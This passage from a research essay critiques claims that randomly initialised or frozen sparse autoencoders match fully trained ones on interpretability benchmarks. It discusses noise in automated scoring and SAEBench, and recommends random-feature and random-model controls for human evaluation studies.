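GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each version, then used each description to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version.

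Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders is too strong. The abstract gives the baselines 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72 on each for the trained autoencoder, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline in the table matches the trained autoencoder on both. The researchers also compared fully trained and frozen versions 30 times, across two autoencoder designs and three layers from two language models. The fully trained version was significantly better at probing in 21 of these comparisons and at causal editing in 20.

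The soft-frozen version's high interpretability score is also less surprising given that its encoder was fully trained. The test is based on when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so randomness in the encoder did lower the score.

The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of a given true feature lying that close to any of the starting directions. But a direction can stay within the limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space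 with 2,304 dimensions, so training could move a direction a long way towards almost any feature.

The paper's experiment on artificial data is more convincing because the researchers knew which features the data contained. They combined 3,200 invented features into artificial activations and trained four autoencoder designs on those activations. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild its input fairly well from the wrong features.

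### How others have interpreted these results

Other researchers' replies are mostly about what the scores measure. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises posts about the random transformers by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers. According to the commenter, they considered the results valid but partly attributed them to the automated method for describing and scoring features. This summary is second-hand, but it fits the finding that the scores missed the difference between single-word and more abstract features.

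More generally, Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that judging a feature through a written description makes it hard to separate how interpretable the feature is from how well someone described it. A mediocre describer could hide a real difference between two sets of features by describing both vaguely.

Noise can hide differences as well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined the scores in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues also used. He recommends against using two of the scores, neither of which appears in the table above, because they are too unreliable. The others varied more across repeated tests of the same autoencoder than researchers tend to assume. A difference of 0.03 between a trained and a partly random autoencoder may therefore mean that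 they are about equally good, or that the test is too noisy to show which is better.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. Both their paper and the one on random transformers used language models to judge interpretability. Human judges might have noticed that a random model's features were mostly single words, but only if asked how abstract the features were. If asked whether the description fit, they would probably have given similar answers.

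### Randomising the model or the feature

A random feature tests whether a description suits an item better than another description would, while a random model tests whether the method would have found equally good descriptions if the model had learned nothing. A study can easily pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose people accept 80% of the real features from a trained model and 20% of the random ones, while the figures for an untrained version are 78% and 20%. People can clearly tell real features from random ones in both cases, but the gaps are 60 and 58 percentage points, so training accounts for only 2 points of the difference. A human study could measure the effect of training directly by including real and random features from both models.

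Whether the small difference matters depends on the claim. Someone who says that a language model has learned to detect deception needs to show that an untrained model doesn't yield the same feature. But if the goal is to learn what kinds of replies a dataset contains, any feature that describes the replies accurately will do, including one from an untrained model.

For claims about people's preferences, the equivalent of a random model is a dataset with shuffled choices. Researchers keep every pair of replies but pick each winner at random, then select the features that best predict these random winners. Annotators might accept many of these features, because the features would still be active and describe the replies correctly. If annotators accepted them as often as features selected from the real choices, the acceptance rate would be no evidence that the method had discovered what people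 prefer.

### Why the simple control is still worth running

A random-feature control is a minimum test. If annotators accept random features as often as the ones the method chose, even a high acceptance rate is no reason to think the method's choices are better than random. The method may still be good, since the annotators may have misunderstood the question, but the researchers will need other evidence to show it.

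The random-feature control also takes little work. About 50 judgements of each kind are usually enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the preference study, and researchers can use the same items and question for both. Near misses take longer to prepare, and edited replies or untrained models can require a separate experiment. It therefore makes sense to run the random-feature control in a small pilot and move on to the harder comparisons only if the method passes.
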